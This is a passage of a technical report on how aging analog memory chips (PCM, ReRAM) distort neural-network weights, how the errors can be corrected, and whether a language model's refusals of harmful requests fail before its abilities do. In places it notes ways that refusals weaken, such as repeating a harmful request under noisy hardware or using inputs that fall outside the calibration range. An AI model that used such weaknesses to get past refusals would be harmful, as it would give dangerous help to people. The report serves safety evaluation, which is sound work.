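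The effect is strongest in the glassy state, so heat changes some weights proportionally more than others. In an ordinary PCM array, a warm day could change the balance between weights, and cooling would largely reverse the change. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* notes that continuous cooling is feasible in large facilities but much harder in small devices with little power to spare. Analog chips in drones and cars will have to work across a wide range of temperatures.

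Strong heat can also permanently damage stored values. If PCM glass gets hot enough, it crystallizes, and its conductance rises instead of falling. Syed and colleagues found that two stored values stayed stable at 85 °C.

### Wear and stuck devices

Each time a chip rewrites a PCM cell, it may melt and refreeze part of the material. Over many cycles, the elements in the alloy can separate, and eventually the cell stops responding. Syed and colleagues tested their new cell with bursts of melting pulses. They report its endurance as over 1 million cycles in one passage and over 100 million in another. They describe this as a hundredfold improvement over undoped versions of the same material, and think that confining the material tightly keeps its elements from separating.

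Whether 1 million cycles is enough depends on how often the chip rewrites its weights and how many pulses each rewrite takes. For each rewrite, Le Gallo and colleagues allowed up to 30 attempts per device, while Falcone and colleagues needed an average of 11 pulses to come within 2% of the target and 89 to come within 0.2%. If a chip rewrites its weights every day and uses 30 pulses each time, each device receives about 110,000 pulses in ten years, or 11% of a million-cycle lifetime.

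An endurance that is ample for a chip with fixed weights could be too low for one that keeps learning in place. If a device receives one learning pulse per second, and each pulse causes as much wear as a full cycle, it will reach 1 million cycles in less than 12 days and 100 million in a little over three years. Small learning pulses may cause less wear than full melting pulses, so these are cautious estimates.

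Endurance figures also tend to describe typical devices, as Syed and colleagues' test does, but a large chip has many devices that are not typical. IBM's speech-recognition system used more than 140 million PCM devices. If one in 100,000 failed early, more than 1,400 would be stuck.

The effect of a stuck device depends on the value at which it is stuck. In the second column of the two-by-two array, the device on the first row should have a conductance of 4 µS, and the column's correct output is 2.4 µA. If this device is stuck at zero, its weight is lost and the output falls to 1.6 µA. If it is stuck at 25 µS, the highest value that Joshi and colleagues used on their chip, it adds a large false weight and the output rises to 6.6 µA.

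The spacecraft simulation tested the first kind of fault. Its network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, with eight devices sharing each weight, and the researchers set randomly chosen devices to their minimum conductance. The loss was about 0.07 without faults and rose to about 0.34 with 10% of devices stuck. Retraining brought it down to about 0.086. With more than 10% stuck, the network did about as badly as an untrained one.

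Each weight is shared among eight devices, so a single fault removes only part of it. But if 10% of devices fail at random, 57% of weights will have at least one stuck device. The simulation did not test devices stuck at a high conductance, which could do more damage.

Real chips have some bad devices from the start. On Joshi and colleagues' chip, the writing procedure failed to reach the target on 0.9% of the devices that needed a nonzero value. Joshi and colleagues had not screened out faulty devices, but the network still came within about 0.1 percentage points of its digital accuracy. On Le Gallo and colleagues' chip, in 63 of the 64 cores, more than 99% of cells could reach both the high and low values they needed. In the remaining core, 98.4% could, which left about 1,000 of its 65,536 cells out of range. So networks can work well when about 1% of their devices are imperfect, at least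 if the faults are there from the start and the task is fairly simple.

### Wear from reading

A chip with fixed weights rarely writes to its devices but reads them constantly. If it runs its network 1,000 times per second, it reads each device about 300 billion times in ten years. PCM and ReRAM devices use the same electrical path for reading and writing, so a reading voltage that is too high can change the stored value. Gross and colleagues' electrochemical cells have separate paths and can take signals of up to 2 volts without losing their state.

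Designers limit the risk by reading at low voltages. Syed and colleagues read their PCM cells at 0.1 volts. Falcone and colleagues measured resistance at 0.2 volts, compared with the 1.3 to 1.5 volts that switch their ReRAM devices. This margin is comfortable for any one reading, but hundreds of billions of readings could still have an effect, and none of these experiments tested anything close to that number. Reading may also influence drift. The low-temperature study cites earlier work in which the rate of drift depended on the reading current.

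Writing to one device could also disturb its neighbors, but Gross and colleagues found no change in nearby cells. To imitate heat from a neighbor, they also heated a cell to around 165 °C without applying the full writing voltage, and its value stayed the same.

### Faults in shared circuits

A stuck device affects one weight, but a fault in a supporting circuit can affect many. On Le Gallo and colleagues' chip, each row of 256 weights shares one analog-to-digital converter. If that converter's output becomes 5% too low, the effect is the same as shrinking all 256 weights by 5%. A single correction factor for the whole core cannot fix this, because it would also change the core's other 255 outputs.

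The converters vary from the day they are made, so engineers measure their errors and store corrections on the chip. This calibration does not depend on the network, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they load new weights. It could become outdated as the circuits age, but Le Gallo and colleagues report no tests of aging converters.

The circuits that write the weights are another weak point. Each core has 32 of them, and each one serves eight columns, or 2,048 weights. If one failed, the chip could still appear to run normally, because the affected weights would go on working, but they would keep drifting and the chip could no longer rewrite them. A power supply fault could affect even more weights. On the test system, the eight cores in each row shared their supplies, so a single fault could reach more than 500,000.

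In some environments, the supporting circuits may fail before the devices that store the weights. The spacecraft paper notes that PCM and ReRAM can resist radiation well, but that the converters and control circuits around them may need special protection.

### When changes arrive

Drift is fastest when a chip is new. Engineers can observe a chip for a day or a week and reasonably forecast how far its average conductance will fall over the following year. Wear depends on the number of write cycles rather than the chip's age, and early measurements may show little sign of it.

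Suppose the devices on a chip last 1 million cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 100,000. About 0.1% of them will have failed after 700,000 cycles, 2% after 800,000 and 16% after 900,000. The share of failed devices passes 10%, the level beyond which retraining no longer rescued the simulated spacecraft controller, at about 870,000 cycles.

Failures in shared circuits can be even more abrupt, since a single broken converter or power supply changes hundreds or thousands of weights at once. A chip that has barely changed for five years has probably finished most of its drift, but its stability is much weaker evidence of when its parts will start to fail.

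## What correction can restore, and what it cannot

Engineers can recover much of the accuracy lost to drift, but only rewriting the chip moves individual weights back toward their intended values. The other remedies compensate for weights that have already moved or limit the movement in advance, and none of them repairs a stuck device. The experiments in this section measured accuracy or similar scores on ordinary tasks, so any conclusions about refusals are inferences.

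### One factor for a whole array

The simplest form of drift compensation rescales all of an array's outputs by one number. Suppose a column should give the output

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each w is a weight and each x is an input. If every weight shrinks by the same factor c, the column gives cy, and dividing by c restores y exactly. If each weight wᵢ shrinks by its own factor cᵢ, an engineer can still divide by an average factor c̄, but the result is

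y + Σ (cᵢ/c̄ − 1) wᵢxᵢ

The sum after y is a residual error. Every weight that drifted more or less than average contributes to it. The error also depends on the inputs, so the same correction can work well for one request and badly for another.

To find the factor, Joshi and colleagues read the total current from some of an array's columns at a fixed voltage and divide it by the total from the same columns just after writing. If the conductance of the 10 µS device in the first section's two-by-two array falls by 20% and that of the other three falls by 10%, the total drops from 35 to 30.5 µS, giving a factor of about 0.87. The column currents are then 2.05 and 2.16 µA, and dividing by the factor raises them to 2.35 and 2.48 µA. The correct values are 2.5 and 2.4 µA, so the total current is about right, but the second output is still larger when the first should be.

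This correction kept Joshi and colleagues' image network accurate for a day. According to Spoon and colleagues, the errors that remain after it act like a random walk, with each conductance wandering away from its intended value. They simulated a month of BERT running on PCM, with the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correction greatly slowed the loss of accuracy, but the network matched its digital original only when they also used hardware-aware training.

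### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image networks use batch normalization, which shifts and scales each channel of a layer's output using an average and a spread recorded during training. Drift makes these statistics out of date. Joshi and colleagues updated them by sending calibration images through the aged network. This corrects each channel separately, whereas the simpler method applies one correction to the whole array.

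With the conductances from the day-long hardware experiment, accuracy stayed above 93.5%, 0.9 points better than with the single factor. In simulations of one year, the advantage was 1.8 points on the same ten-class task and 7 points for a 34-layer network on a 1,000-class task.

A channel's output combines many weights, and updating two statistics cannot restore those weights' relative sizes. The new statistics also go out of date. In a simulation in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference*, a 50-layer image network is calibrated only once, one second after it is written to PCM. Five days later, its accuracy is 7.2%.

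Flash-type cells need both kinds of correction. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) measured floating-gate cells after 10, 30 and 60 days at room temperature. As the cells lost charge, their current rose, which is the opposite of how PCM drifts. The team fitted a statistical model to the measurements and used it to simulate two image networks. One correction adjusted the read voltage to offset the average change, and the other re-estimated the normalization statistics.

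On the ten-class task, the reference accuracy was 93.7%. After 60 days, new statistics alone gave 59.6%, and the two corrections together gave 91.4%. On a 100-class task, the reference was 82.1%, and the corresponding figures were 45.9% and 78.3%. The new statistics correct the effect of random drift on each channel's average and spread, but they leave the random errors in individual weights. Brazzini and colleagues' description of them as compensating for the random part of the drift is therefore only partly true. Even with both corrections, the gap to the reference grew between day 10 and day 60, from 1.2 to 2.3 points on the ten-class task and from 1.8 to 3.8 on the 100-class task.

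Language models get little from this remedy. Their normalization layers calculate fresh statistics for every word, so there are no stored ones to update.

### Small digital corrections

Another approach leaves the analog weights alone and places a small digital layer beside each array. The digital layer receives the same inputs, computes a correction and adds it to the array's output.

*VeRA+* describes a way to prepare the corrections before the chip goes into service. Engineers simulate the network's drift at a series of times, each 1.5 times as late as the one before. Whenever the simulated accuracy is in danger of falling below a chosen limit, they train a new set of correction values on labeled examples. The finished chip needs only a clock to select the set that matches its age. With a permitted accuracy loss of 2.5%, 11 sets covered ten years.

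The simulated results for ReRAM after ten years were:

| Network and task | Without drift | After 10 years, uncorrected | After 10 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 100 image classes | 68.8% | 9.1% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 image classes | 76.1% | 0.1% | 70.3% |
| BERT-base, spotting duplicate questions | 90.1% | 88.8% | 90.1% |

The researchers also wrote ResNet-20 onto five ReRAM arrays, read the conductances back after a week, and ran the network in software with the corrections. Accuracy was close to the drift-free level.

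Every chip of the same age gets the same correction values, so these values cannot contain information about errors specific to one chip. The gains must come from offsetting the errors that the chips share and making the network less sensitive to those that differ.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, fit the correction to the individual chip. They run a few images through both the chip and the digital original, then adjust the digital layers until each layer's output matches the original's. In a simulation with 20% random drift, ResNet-20 scored 45.1% on the 100-class task. Calibrating with a single image raised this to 58.4%, compared with 65.6% for the original.

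Digital layers like these are small because they are low-rank, which means they can change only a few patterns in how a layer responds. Independent random errors are spread across many patterns, so in a 512-by-512 array the best rank-4 correction would remove only about 3% of their total squared size. Accuracy probably recovers by much more than this because ordinary inputs use a limited range of patterns, and calibration concentrates the correction on those. Unusual inputs, including prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, may fall outside that range.

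### Devices that drift less

The liner in Syed and colleagues' PCM cell, described in August 2026, reduces drift in the cell itself. In the glassy states, drift exponents were up to 20 times lower than in an older IBM cell design. If all the exponents are close to zero, they differ little from one another, so the liner should also reduce the spread that remains after rescaling.

These results come from a small hardware array, which multiplied with more than 5 bits of precision, while comparable analog systems usually reach 3 to 4. Errors were larger for values near the crystalline end of the range, where the liner has less influence. A new cell design also cannot help chips already in service.

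How engineers write a value can matter as much as the device. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, set ReRAM values with weak pulses that only lower the conductance. After 90 days, conductance had changed by less than 3 µS in 90.7% of 3,456 devices. The researchers also read a trained network's devices every two seconds for 25 hours, about 45,000 times each, and the network's accuracy stayed within roughly half a point of its starting value. When they wrote a similar set of weights in a more conventional way, the network lost almost 3 points of accuracy in the same test.

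### Training for tolerance

Hardware-aware training leaves the errors in place, but the network settles on weights that still work when each is slightly wrong.

In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) simulated how 11 networks would perform on PCM for up to a year without rewriting the weights. The table gives error rates for four of the networks.

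| Network and task | Digital original | After 1 year, ordinary training | After 1 year, hardware-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, 10 image classes | 5.8% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 image classes | 23.9% | 46.3% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 image classes | 25.6% | 53.7% | 30.9% |
| Recurrent network, speech recognition | 14.1% | 14.8% | 14.4% |

Rasch and colleagues counted a network as equal to its digital original if it kept more than 99% of the original's advantage over random guessing. Five of the 11 networks met this standard after one hour, and two did after a year.

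They also tested stuck devices, with one pair of devices per weight. The least robust network lost a further 1% of its accuracy when 0.42% of its devices were stuck at zero. Devices stuck at a random or maximum value did more damage, and as few as 0.05% caused a noticeable drop in accuracy in some large image networks. Designs that share each weight among several pairs should tolerate more stuck devices.

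One round of training may not suit a chip's whole life. *VeRA+* notes that a network trained to withstand the small errors of the first hours typically fails after years of drift, and that one trained for years of drift performs poorly early on.

The method in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference* gets some of the same tolerance without training. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, so a few very large weights magnify the effect of every conductance error. The method mixes the weights mathematically before writing them to reduce these extremes, and digital circuits undo the mixing afterward. In a simulation of five days without rewriting, the image networks lost at most 1.7 points, while Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, lost more.

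### Rewriting the chip

Rewriting from the reference copy corrects each weight separately, so it removes the spread as well as the average change. It also wears the memory cells, adds new programming noise and, in PCM, restarts the drift.

Rewriting a chip adds new noise, so the chip does not return to the exact state that passed its tests. In this respect, it is like a second chip programmed from the same file. On Joshi and colleagues' chip, a typical conductance just after writing had a standard deviation of 0.94 µS, or 3.8% of the maximum. If the errors are independent each time, two writings of the same weight will typically differ by about 5% of the maximum.

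The restart of drift that Boybat and colleagues found is a bigger obstacle. Even a partial crystallizing pulse triggers it, however far the device has drifted. The table shows the effect on a rewriting schedule, using the example exponents from the previous section. The last column assumes 30 pulses per rewrite.

| Rewriting schedule | Largest spread between devices | Pulses per device in 10 years |
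|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 16% | 30 |
| Monthly | 12% | 3,600 |
| Daily | 8% | 110,000 |
| Hourly | 5% | 2.6 million |

Rewriting monthly for ten years would cut the largest spread only from 16% to 12%. Rewriting hourly would cut it much more, but would exceed a lifetime of 1 million cycles in about four years.

Repairing only the worst devices causes another problem in PCM. If an engineer rewrites a tenth of a year-old array, the rewritten devices lose about a third of their conductance over the next day, while their neighbors barely change. A single correction factor for the array cannot fix this, because the two groups need different ones. It would be safer to rewrite the whole array at once, or to set the repaired devices to a higher conductance to allow for the expected loss.

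The time it takes to rewrite weights matters less if rewriting is rare. Dong and colleagues estimate that each attempt to write a ReRAM weight takes 100 nanoseconds, or 2.56 seconds for one pass through a network with 25.6 million weights. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would take 100 seconds per pass, and 50 minutes if every weight needed 30 attempts. An operator could accept that once a month, but not if the weights needed constant adjustment.

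Engineers can also save endurance by rewriting fewer devices. *Efficient Reprogramming of Memristive Crossbars for DNNs* (Farias and Kung, 2024) reports cutting rewriting by a factor of 3.7 for one image network and 21 for another, while keeping accuracy within 1%. One of its two techniques skips some of the devices that hold the least significant part of each weight. These devices have little effect on accuracy, but their effect on refusals is unknown.

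### Recovered scores and recovered behavior

Every remedy applied to a chip in service produces a system that differs somewhat from the one that passed the tests. How much this matters depends partly on how many values the correction can adjust. A network can learn new behavior through a digital layer with a million trained weights, but not through a single correction factor per array.

What a correction restores also depends on what engineers tuned it to do. New normalization statistics match the averages on a set of calibration images. *VeRA+* tunes its corrections to produce the right labels on a particular task. Dong and colleagues tune theirs to reproduce the digital network's outputs, which is closer to restoring the original, but only for the images they use. None of these targets includes refusing a harmful request.

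A large language model's abilities can recover unevenly. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) simulated Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, with 6.7% random weight noise. They then trained small digital layers on examples of following instructions. Unlike drift, the noise did not grow over time.

| Test | Digital | With noise | With noise and digital layers | Share of loss recovered |
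|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 78.9% | 29.5% | 67.7% | 77% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.6% | 42.1% | 80.1% | 72% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.4% | 25.3% | 35.7% | 37% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.9% | 51.8% | 55.8% | 18% |

An engineer who checked only the first two tests would have greatly overestimated the recovery on the last one. Refusals could also recover well or badly, and only measuring them would show which.

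A good score after correction does not show that the original network has been restored. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the digital layers on school math problems with 3% noise. The original digital model solved 67.6% of the test problems, and the noisy model solved 38.0%. With the digital layers, the noisy model solved 70.7%, more than the original. Training the layers had both compensated for the noise and improved the model's math, so the result was partly a new model. This is useful for solving math problems, but an earlier safety test would not have covered the new model.

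Engineers could aim corrections at safety directly. A method that matches the digital original could include harmful requests among its calibration inputs, with the original's refusals as the target. A method that uses labeled examples could include examples of refusing. Either would tune the correction to preserve refusals, but engineers would still have to test requests outside the calibration set. Büchel and colleagues did measure safety in language models trained for analog hardware, and the next section covers their results.

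### A device with no reference copy

If a device learned in place and has no reference copy, what engineers can still correct depends on what else they recorded.

Engineers can offset the average drift using only a clock. *Bayes2IMC* (2024) describes a PCM design that lengthens its reading pulses in proportion to (t/T₀)^0.06, where t is the device's age and T₀ is a reference time, and needs no calibration data. If someone recorded each array's total current at the start, engineers can calculate the rescaling factor from measurements. If they kept typical inputs, they can re-estimate normalization statistics. None of these methods corrects the errors of individual devices.

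In principle, engineers could calculate the original weights from later readings. Two readings of a PCM device at different ages give its own drift exponent, and the drift law then gives its starting conductance. But the calculation magnifies small reading errors. With readings after one month and one year, a 1% error in each becomes an error of about 7% in the estimated conductance 25 seconds after writing, even if the device has followed the drift law exactly. That is half the 14% spread that the calculation was supposed to remove.

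The device can also keep learning. Renaudineau and colleagues trained ReRAM arrays of up to 8,064 devices to distinguish four species of bear. The devices stored the weights, and software did most of the arithmetic. Their two-layer networks reached about 90% accuracy. One network, trained with backpropagation, was about three points less accurate after both one month and three months. Another, trained with a rule related to Hinton's forward-only method, lost no accuracy over two months, perhaps because its larger final layer had more redundancy.

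Most of the images that the first network began to get wrong were borderline cases that resembled more than one species. If refusals behave similarly, refusals of borderline requests would change first.

More training could correct such errors, but these devices have a limited range. Each learning pulse lowers a device's conductance, so the team raised or lowered a weight by choosing which device in a pair to pulse. Training took at most about 1,000 pulses per device, and the devices became irregular after about 2,000 to 3,000. The array then needs a reset, which erases what it learned. To switch one array back and forth between bears and birds, the team erased the old network and trained a new one each time.

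The measured endurance would allow more than 1,500 such rounds of training, so the main limit is the training data the engineers have, rather than wear. If they kept the original examples, they can train a replacement with a similar score, but its weights will differ and they will have to restart its safety tests. If the device learned from years of use that nobody recorded, they cannot repeat that training.

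The best protection is to make a reference copy while the device is still in the state that passed its tests, because a copy made years later would preserve the drifted network. An engineer can read out every conductance and save a varied set of requests, including harmful ones, along with the device's answers. The engineer could later use the readings to reprogram the same device, though this would add some new programming noise. The saved answers could serve as targets for later training, but only for requests like those in the set.

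## Whether safe behavior fails before ability does

Random errors in a model's weights sometimes weaken its refusals before its abilities and sometimes after. The order depends on the model, the kind of error and the ability used for comparison.

No one appears to have measured refusals on an aged analog chip. The closest evidence comes from simulations of a new chip, and the rest comes from digital models with added noise.

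### Refusals on a simulated new chip

Büchel and colleagues based their noise on measurements of IBM's 64-core PCM chip. On that chip, larger weights generally have larger errors after writing, but the smallest weights have the largest errors relative to their size. They added this random noise to two chat models, Phi-3-mini (nearly 4 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). They ran each test ten times with fresh noise, which is like writing the same model onto ten different chips.

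The refusal test used XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). GPT-4 judged whether each answer complied fully, refused fully or refused in part.

| Measure | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, with noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts fully refused | 82.0% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
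| Harmless prompts refused, fully or in part | 18.4% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 79.9% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| IFEval (following every instruction in a prompt) | 51.9% | 44.8% | 49.5% | 37.7% |
| ARC-Easy (simple science questions) | 91.1% | 89.0% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| Average of nine ability tests | 70.0% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 35.7% |

Phi-3-mini lost 11% of its refusals, 27% of its math score and 2% of its score on simple science questions. An operator who repeated the math test would have had ample warning, but one who repeated only the science test would probably have passed the chip. In Llama-3.2-1B, ability clearly failed first, with the math score halving while refusals held up.

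Math scores may fall early because each answer depends on many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 97.8% of the time, it solves about 80% of such problems. At 94.8% per step, it solves about 59%. A fall of three percentage points in per-step accuracy is enough to explain the whole drop in Phi-3-mini's score. A refusal depends more on a single decision at the start of the answer.

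Garbled answers would lower the measured refusal rate on harmful prompts, where only full refusals count, and raise it on harmless prompts, where a garbled answer counts as a refusal. Phi-3-mini's refusal rate fell on both, so garbling does not explain its result. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 63.6 to 61.9 points, which suggests that the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to answer either kind.

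Results varied widely between simulated chips. The standard deviation of the refusal rate was 6.7 percentage points for Phi-3-mini and 8.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. Over ten runs, Phi-3-mini's average fall was too large to attribute to chance, but Llama's small rise could be due to chance. Even though Llama's average rose slightly, if the results follow a normal distribution, about 40% of chips running it would refuse less often than the original model, and about 15% would refuse fewer than 70% of the harmful prompts.

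### What hardware-aware training changed

Hardware-aware training made Phi-3-mini's refusals much more stable. The trained version refused 81.5% of harmful prompts without noise and 80.7% with it, and the standard deviation between chips fell to 2.5 points. Its math score still dropped, from 76.2% to 71.4%.

Büchel and colleagues got this result without adding safety examples. They had the original model generate training text, then trained the new version to match the original's outputs while the new version's weights were noisy. They also repeatedly trimmed the largest weights, which lets the remaining weights use larger conductances, where noise is proportionally smaller. On Phi-3-mini, trimming raised average accuracy under noise by about 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5.

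In Llama-3.2-1B, the same training changed refusals far more than chip noise did. Before the model was exposed to any noise, the training raised its refusals of harmful prompts from 77.0% to 88.5% and its refusals of harmless ones from 8.0% to 16.4%. Chip noise then changed each rate by one percentage point or less.

### A year of simulated drift

All the refusal results above concern programming noise, which a chip has on its first day. Büchel and colleagues also simulated up to a year of conductance drift, but they tested its effect only on medical exam questions (MedQA) and harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), not on refusals.

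| Time after writing | MedQA, Phi-3-mini | MedQA, hardware-aware version | ARC-Challenge, Phi-3-mini | ARC-Challenge, hardware-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 52.9% | 49.7% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| 1 minute | 43.5% | 45.9% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| 1 day | 40.8% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| 1 month | 35.8% | 38.0% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| 1 year | 29.3% | 33.7% | 58.9% | 68.6% |

Random guessing would score about 22% on MedQA. Between one minute and one year of drift, ordinary Phi-3-mini lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and the hardware-aware version lost half. The hardware-aware version's refusals were steady under programming noise, but drift degraded its medical knowledge, so it would be unsafe to assume that its refusals would last the year.

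The losses also grew as drift slowed. Phi-3-mini's ARC-Challenge score fell by 6 points between one day and one month, and by 14 points between one month and one year. This is consistent with a model that tolerates errors up to a certain size and then deteriorates quickly.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, looked for such a limit in refusals. They moved a model's weights in a random direction and measured how many harmful requests it answered at each distance. The new weights are

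θ′ = θ + α d

where θ stands for the original weights, d for the random direction and α for the distance. They scaled the direction separately for each layer i:

dᵢ = (rᵢ / ‖rᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here rᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight in the layer, and ‖ ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The scaling gives d the same norm as the layer's weights, so α is the size of the change relative to the weights. For example, a layer with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. At α = 0.1 the change has a norm of 0.5, so the weights might become 3.3 and 3.6. A negative α reverses the sign of every change.

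The experiments covered four open models: LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. At each distance from the original weights, the team sent the model 80 harmful prompts and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases. All four models kept refusing up to some distance, then abruptly stopped. The term safety basin comes from this pattern. The team described ability, however, as declining gradually from the start. They found the basin again with a second set of prompts and a language model as the judge.

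Sample answers from LLaMA2-7B show that either safety or ability can fail first. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years, but also began a guide to creating and distributing viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but failed the sum, saying the question was unclear. At −0.5 and +0.5 it produced gibberish. The changes at −0.25 and +0.25 were the same size, with every sign reversed, so which behavior survived was purely a matter of chance.

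These are answers to one pair of prompts along one random direction. They show that, for this harmful prompt, the edge of the basin was less than 0.25 away on one side and more than 0.25 away on the other. The edge could be elsewhere for another prompt or direction.

Counting key phrases can also misclassify responses. Gibberish counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Conversely, a version of LLaMA2 without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions, which was counted as refusing. However, LLaMA2-7B-chat stayed fluent up to a distance of about 0.4, so gibberish cannot explain why it refused less often at smaller distances.

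The system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's message, strongly affected the results. Peng and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its attack success rate from 100 and averaging over the perturbed versions that still refused something. An early version of Mistral scored 74 with its default system prompt, 21 with none and 86 with LLaMA2's, which explicitly discusses safety. LLaMA2-7B depended much less on the system prompt, scoring 85 with its default and 81 with none.

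This suggests an easy precaution for aging chips, which is to strengthen the system prompt. The prompt is digital text, so it does not drift, and an operator could change it without rewriting any devices. No one has tested whether this would work on aged hardware.

### Ability can form a basin too

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that ability can also hold steady and then collapse. They tested general knowledge, math, coding and refusals in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Scores barely changed until the noise passed a certain level, and then the models rapidly lost all four.

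Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues to scoring. Peng and colleagues judged ability by the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, which change smoothly, while Chen and colleagues judged the answers the model wrote. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 70% to 55% and raises the probability of a wrong one from 30% to 45%. A score based on probabilities falls, but the model still gives the right answer. If the two probabilities become equal, the answer can suddenly change.

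This weakens the idea that refusals are uniquely brittle. Some of the contrast between a sudden loss of safety and a gradual loss of ability may come from measuring safety as yes-or-no and ability on a continuous scale. But it doesn't show that safety and ability fail at the same point, and in practice the limits differ between models.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, while the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral's model, the safety basin was significantly narrower than the general-knowledge basin. A general-knowledge test might therefore detect degradation in time for Llama or Qwen, but in Mistral's model safety could fail before the test showed a decline.

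In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score began to fall at a slightly lower noise level than the math score. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each weight. The refusal score stayed perfect up to a noise level of 0.001, while the math and general knowledge scores stayed constant up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The difference between refusals and math may be trivial, since a single bad answer is enough to lower a perfect score.

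The width of Qwen's safety basin is also uncertain. From a separate statistical test, Chen and colleagues conclude that refusals stay fully intact in more than 90% of random directions at a noise level of 0.01. But in the detailed results, refusals stop being perfect at a tenth of that level, and coding had reached zero well below it. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the tests scaled noise differently.

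Larger models tolerated more noise. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, declined smoothly and had no clear basin. The basins of the 32-billion-weight model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider safety basin in LLaMA2-13B than in LLaMA2-7B. This should help future analog chips that run large language models, but the chips available in 2026 hold small networks, which probably tolerate the least noise.

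Training can widen a basin. Chen and colleagues propose adding random noise to the weights at each training step, which is close to what engineers already do in hardware-aware training. This similarity makes the steady refusals of the hardware-aware Phi-3-mini less surprising.

### Noise in the signals

In 2025, Shahani and colleagues gave the clearest report of refusals failing before ability under random noise. They added the noise to activations (the signals that pass between layers) in several open models, without changing the weights. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. *Aligned but Fragile*, discussed earlier, also found that more attacks succeeded with noise in the activations.

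This seems to contradict the results for Phi-3-mini, whose math suffered more than its refusals. But noise in activations behaves differently from an error in a weight. If a layer's weights W contain an error E, its output for an input x is

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

For a given input, the extra term Ex is the same every time, whereas the extra term from noisy activations varies.

Drift and stuck devices cause the first kind of error, at least over the length of a conversation, and read noise causes the second. The result from Shahani and colleagues is therefore more relevant to read noise, which even a new chip has, than to aging.

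The difference between fresh noise and fixed errors also affects how a failure would appear to users. Suppose fresh noise gives a model a 1% chance of answering a harmful request that it normally refuses. Someone who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the errors are fixed and the model always picks its most likely next word, it responds to the request the same way every time.

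Strong noise does not always produce harmful answers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested models that pass their internal signals through the same layers several times, and added noise to those signals between passes. The strongest noise removed refusals, but the answers were broken or off topic. Weaker noise made some models refuse more often, because they skipped their reasoning and replied with a one-line refusal.

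A test that only counted refusals would score the strong noise as a safety failure and the weaker noise as an improvement. But the broken answers under strong noise gave no harmful help, and the extra refusals under weaker noise came from models that had stopped reasoning. To know whether a chip has become more dangerous, a tester has to check whether its answers would help someone do harm.

### Drift compared with the basin

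The results so far use different scales, but a rough conversion is possible for drift. Suppose each weight wᵢ changes to wᵢ(1 + eᵢ), where the errors eᵢ are independent and have a standard deviation of s. The squared norm of the change is

Σ wᵢ²eᵢ² ≈ s² Σ wᵢ²

Dividing by the squared norm of the weights and taking the square root gives s. In the earlier drift example, the spread between devices is 8% after one day and 16% after ten years, so these spreads are about 0.08 and 0.16 on the scale that Peng and colleagues use.

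Programming noise can be expressed on the same scale. In the simulations by Büchel and colleagues, the weights of Phi-3-mini had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 decibels. By the usual formula, the noise is then about 0.25 times the size of the weight. The researchers also repeated their ability tests with noise 1.5 and 2 times as strong.

| Change in the weights | Approximate size | Observed effect |
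|---|---|---|
| Drift spread after one day, in the example | 0.08 | Not measured |
| Drift spread after ten years, in the example | 0.16 | Not measured |
| PCM programming noise, Phi-3-mini | 0.25 | Refusals fell from 82% to 73%, average ability from 70% to about 62% |
| Random change, LLaMA2-7B | 0.25 | Answered a harmful prompt in one direction and refused it in the other |
| Programming noise × 1.5, Phi-3-mini | 0.38 | Average ability fell to 50% |
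| Random change, LLaMA2-7B | above 0.4 | Lost fluency |
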